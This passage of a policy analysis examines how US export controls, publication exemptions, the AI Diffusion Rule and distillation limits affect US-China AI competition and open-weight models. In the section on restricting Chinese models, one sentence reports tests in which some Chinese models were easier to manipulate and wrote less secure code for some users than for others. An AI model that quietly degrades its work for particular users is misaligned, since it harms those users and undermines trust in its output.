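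The meaning of the earlier record is also disputed. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depended on capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, some of the progress attributed to efficient methods came from distillation, and Chinese laboratories may now slow down even if they keep all their chips. But the committee has an interest in treating Chinese success as theft, and the exchange counts discussed earlier are too small to account for all of China's progress.

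Comparing companies could help separate the causes. Triolo said that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If Moonshot's large new models are delayed and DeepSeek's are not, rented chips are the more likely cause. If all the companies improve more slowly between flagship releases, the loss of training data is more likely. Alibaba is harder to compare because it has a stockpile and its own chips.

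### Substitutes or complements

The evidence that efficient methods can replace chips is strongest for running models. Chinese laboratories have also kept pace in training better than their compute would suggest, but the evidence that they still need more chips is stronger for training than for running models.

| Observation | View it supports | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent runs its models on relatively few domestic chips | Efficiency replaces chips | Applies only to inference |
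| Open-weight models' lag in cyber fell to 4 to 7 months | Efficiency replaces chips | Distillation may explain part of it |
| Z.ai says its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 matches models three or four times as large | Efficiency replaces chips | A company's own claim |
| Buyers pay a premium for smuggled chips | Both are needed | Some may want them only for inference |
| DeepSeek failed to train a model on Huawei's chips | Both are needed | Software may have been the problem |
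| Moonshot and Tencent expect slower releases | Both are needed | Forecasts, mostly unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s | Either | Nobody knows what it would have built with more |
| Chinese models have trailed by about seven months | Either | The compute behind them is uncertain |

GLM-5.4 is the most interesting of these cases because Z.ai released it on 23 November, while its much larger GLM-5.5 was late. The company used a new design to get more out of an existing model, which is what a laboratory short of chips would be expected to do if efficiency can replace them. But Z.ai did not abandon the larger model, so it evidently expects better methods with more compute to beat better methods alone.

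Chan told Lin that the gap between Chinese models and the leading American ones would probably widen in the near term, and that China would become less vulnerable to foreign controls as its developers moved to domestic chips. He thinks the real benchmark is how well Chinese models trained entirely on those chips perform.

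## Why chip controls do not cover published methods

BIS can stop Nvidia from shipping a chip to Shanghai, but it has no comparable power over a published paper. The chip controls are part of its Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use an item. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as in force in August 2026, the regulations do not cover unclassified technology or software once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. A researcher may also send an unpublished manuscript or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal editor if the aim is to publish it. The only exceptions are certain encryption software and computer files for making firearms.

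The next provision, § 734.8, excludes the results of fundamental research even before publication. BIS defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If a company keeps a result secret, it becomes subject to the regulations. The company doesn't necessarily need a licence to share it abroad, because BIS requires one only for certain items, destinations, users and purposes. Still, BIS could in principle restrict a training method that Anthropic keeps secret, though not the same method published in a paper.

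The exclusion applies even to companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions. BIS has advised that collaboration limited to fundamental research falls outside the list's licensing requirements. The regulations control exports, so they do not stop American engineers from reading DeepSeek's papers.

Congress could narrow these exclusions, but the First Amendment limits how far it could go. In the 1990s EFF, a digital-rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that code is protected speech. In a comment that Lawfare discusses, a group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that courts might extend this protection to publishing model weights. That question is still open, but research papers are clearly speech. Congress has let the government classify sensitive nuclear research,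 but a similar law for AI might require officials to block papers before publication, which American courts rarely allow.

### Weights under the diffusion rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration never enforced and later withdrew, went further than any other general rule towards controlling models themselves. It still left published ones alone. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the controls applied to the weights of closed models trained with at least 1e26 operations. A closed model above that threshold was also exempt if it was less powerful than the best open-weight model. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that BIS measured power by training operations, including any fine-tuning. A closed model therefore needed a licence only if

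C ≥ 1e26 and C ≥ C_open

where C is its training compute and C_open is that of the published model trained with the most. If someone had published a model trained with 3e26 operations, a closed model trained with 2e26 would no longer have needed a licence. The threshold could thus "float upwards", as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts it. A company could also build a closed model on published weights without a licence, provided that its additional training took no more than 1e25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

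Withholding a closed model from a competitor achieves little if the competitor can download an equally good one. But the AI Diffusion Rule compared models by training operations, which are a poor measure of how good a model is. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the training operations, and the rule would have treated it as far weaker. If an open developer had used only 5e25 operations to match a closed model trained with 1.5e26, the closed model would still have needed a licence. Efficiency gains also let closed developers stay below the threshold, since a threefold gain would reduce a run of 2e26 operations to about 6.7e25. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* supported the framework, but raised algorithmic progress as a consideration for future updates and suggested changing how the rule defined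 controlled models in relation to open ones.

The exemption also fits awkwardly with the rule's purpose. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited the danger that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. An open-weight model with that ability would have been exempt, and its release could have freed closed models from the controls too. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

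The rule placed few restrictions on methods. WilmerHale notes that it did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. The main exception was a security condition requiring approved data-centre operators to protect "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as carefully as advanced weights. The same conditions exempted the intentional publication of weights, data or code (BIS, 2025).

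### What each country loses if the other stops publishing

Suppose that American and Chinese developers each discover half of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, so that either group alone would manage about 1.7-fold. The Americans have ten times as much compute, and neither side's compute grows. In the toy model used earlier, the results depend on who publishes:

| Who publishes | American yearly gain | Chinese yearly gain | Compute gap acts like, after a year | Time for China to reach the present American level |
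|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 10 | 2.1 years |
| Only the Americans | 1.7 | 3 | 5.8 | 2.1 years |
| Only the Chinese | 3 | 1.7 | 17 | 4.2 years |
| Neither | 1.7 | 1.7 | 10 | 4.2 years |

American secrecy increases the American lead and delays China, while Chinese secrecy reduces the lead without delaying China, because Chinese developers still have their own methods. An American policy that led Chinese developers to stop publishing would therefore reduce the American lead, by an amount that depends on how much closed American developers take from Chinese research. If Chinese papers supply only a tenth of the American gain, the effective gap after losing them for a year would be 9, not 5.8.

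OpenAI's and Google's released models contain no method that clearly comes from a current Chinese laboratory, which is evidence for the smaller loss. But neither company has disclosed enough about its training to rule out the larger one. The table is also based on the assumption that undisclosed methods stay secret, although DeepSeek released a reasoning model 130 days after OpenAI announced o1.

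### Secrecy and security at American laboratories

The best argument for publishing less is concern about dangerous capabilities. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma, 2026), models how the cost of reproducing a capability falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so that more and more people find the capability worth acquiring. If American laboratories withhold an efficient method, fewer people can afford to copy the capabilities it makes possible. The companies also have a commercial reason to withhold methods, and most closed developers already publish less than they used to.

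Secrecy would also slow American academics, start-ups and competing closed laboratories. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses three components that Google published, and OpenAI might not have had them if Google had kept them private. Publishing a method can benefit its developer when others improve it and share their results, as Moonshot did when it adapted Muon and published its own large-scale tests. A laboratory that keeps an optimiser secret has to pay for such tests itself.

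Companies could ask the government to review sensitive papers before publishing them. Under § 734.8, research that goes through voluntary government review still counts as intended for publication if the researchers respect the outcome. Officials could then hold back a few dangerous results without ending publication in general, but they would have to recognise which results were dangerous.

There is a stronger case for tighter security around methods that are already secret. It slows their spread through theft and departing employees, and American developers can still use the methods that Chinese laboratories publish. Under the diffusion rule, approved data centres would have had to guard against insider threats and apply extra vetting to anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. But if vetting drove Chinese researchers away from American institutions, they would take their knowledge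 to competitors.

Export law can already affect a laboratory's own staff, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later, the department exempted those employees and certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5.

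### Limits on distillation

Anthropic, OpenAI and the administration can argue that distillation gives American developers nothing in return. Only a Chinese laboratory and its users benefit when it trains on Claude's answers, whereas anyone can use a method it publishes. Limiting distillation would mainly slow Chinese post-training and would not in itself deprive American developers of any research. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in keeping cheaper competitors out of their market.

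So far most of the limits are technical. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic stopped users from editing conversation history, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract, and separated its older and newer models more strictly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation, but officials had taken no punitive action by November, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

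The order to Anthropic shows how disruptive a broad limit on access can be. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone. One customer with employees in Canada sued. Fable evidently had customers before 1 July, the release date that sceptics cited in the dispute over Kimi K3, so Moonshot may have had more time to collect Fable's answers than the sceptics assumed.

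The legal basis was also weak. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to software as not being an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the risk of distillation probably does not justify treating access as a release of the technology. The regulations do not count giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of learning from a model's answers is hardly a better reason to control access to the model.

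### Restrictions on American use of Chinese models

In November 2026, two House committees proposed banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. Hindustan Times reports that officials were also considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose their use of Chinese models.

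Supporters fear hidden security flaws and dependence on a rival power. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese models were easier to manipulate than American ones, and several Chinese models wrote less secure code for some users than for others. These results are a good reason to keep such models out of a power station's control software, but a weaker reason to discourage an online shop from using one. In *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, Uren (2026) calls the House report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks and thinks dependence is the bigger danger.

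The restrictions would mainly affect American businesses. On one service that directs requests to different models, 60% of American token requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. According to the House report, such figures may understate use because they miss models that companies run on their own machines. The figures also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share could be lower. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere built the coding model for its Cursor software on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A ban on private use would hurt a company like Anysphere and bring OpenAI more customers.

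None of these measures would prevent a frontier laboratory from adopting a method described in a Chinese paper. A ban on downloading weights would make methods harder to check, because researchers could no longer run the model or test changes to it. An Entity List designation would affect the spread of methods even less, because the list restricts what Americans may send to the listed companies, and published papers are outside the regulations. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, says instead that listing Chinese laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology. The greater risk to American developers is that Chinese companies would have less reason to publish if fewer foreigners could use their models.

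### Support for American open-weight developers

Uren would rather the United States build its own open-weight models than obstruct China's. In September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open Source AI Debate* likewise recommends that policymakers keep both open and closed models in the market and not treat open ones as the problem.

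The Manhattan Institute, which favours competition in AI, proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risks. The institute admits that few models would be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the companies' intellectual property.

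This proposal would not slow any developer, and it would help Chinese developers too, because they could download the American models and distil from their full token probabilities. The laboratories would therefore be cooperating against distillation of their best models while releasing others that anyone could distil. That could still be worthwhile if the released models were well behind the frontier.

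The main benefit for closed developers would be a source of open research that did not depend on Chinese companies. A release schedule for weights would provide this only if developers also described their methods more fully than OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

### Chinese developers' own decisions

Chinese companies may stop publishing regardless of US policy, but the evidence since 2025 is mixed. Alibaba has kept its best models closed, including Qwen 4. Baidu, however, has released the weights of some flagship models after years of keeping them private, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. DeepSeek was still publishing detailed technical reports in September 2026.

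Chinese companies' reasons for openness could also change. If they give models away partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves, more chips would let them sell access instead. The House committees believe that Beijing promotes open models to make other countries dependent on them. That would be a reason to keep releasing weights but not to publish methods, since a customer can depend on a model without knowing how to train one. A Chinese laboratory could keep giving its models away but stop explaining how it made them, and American developers would lose the part of its work most useful to them.
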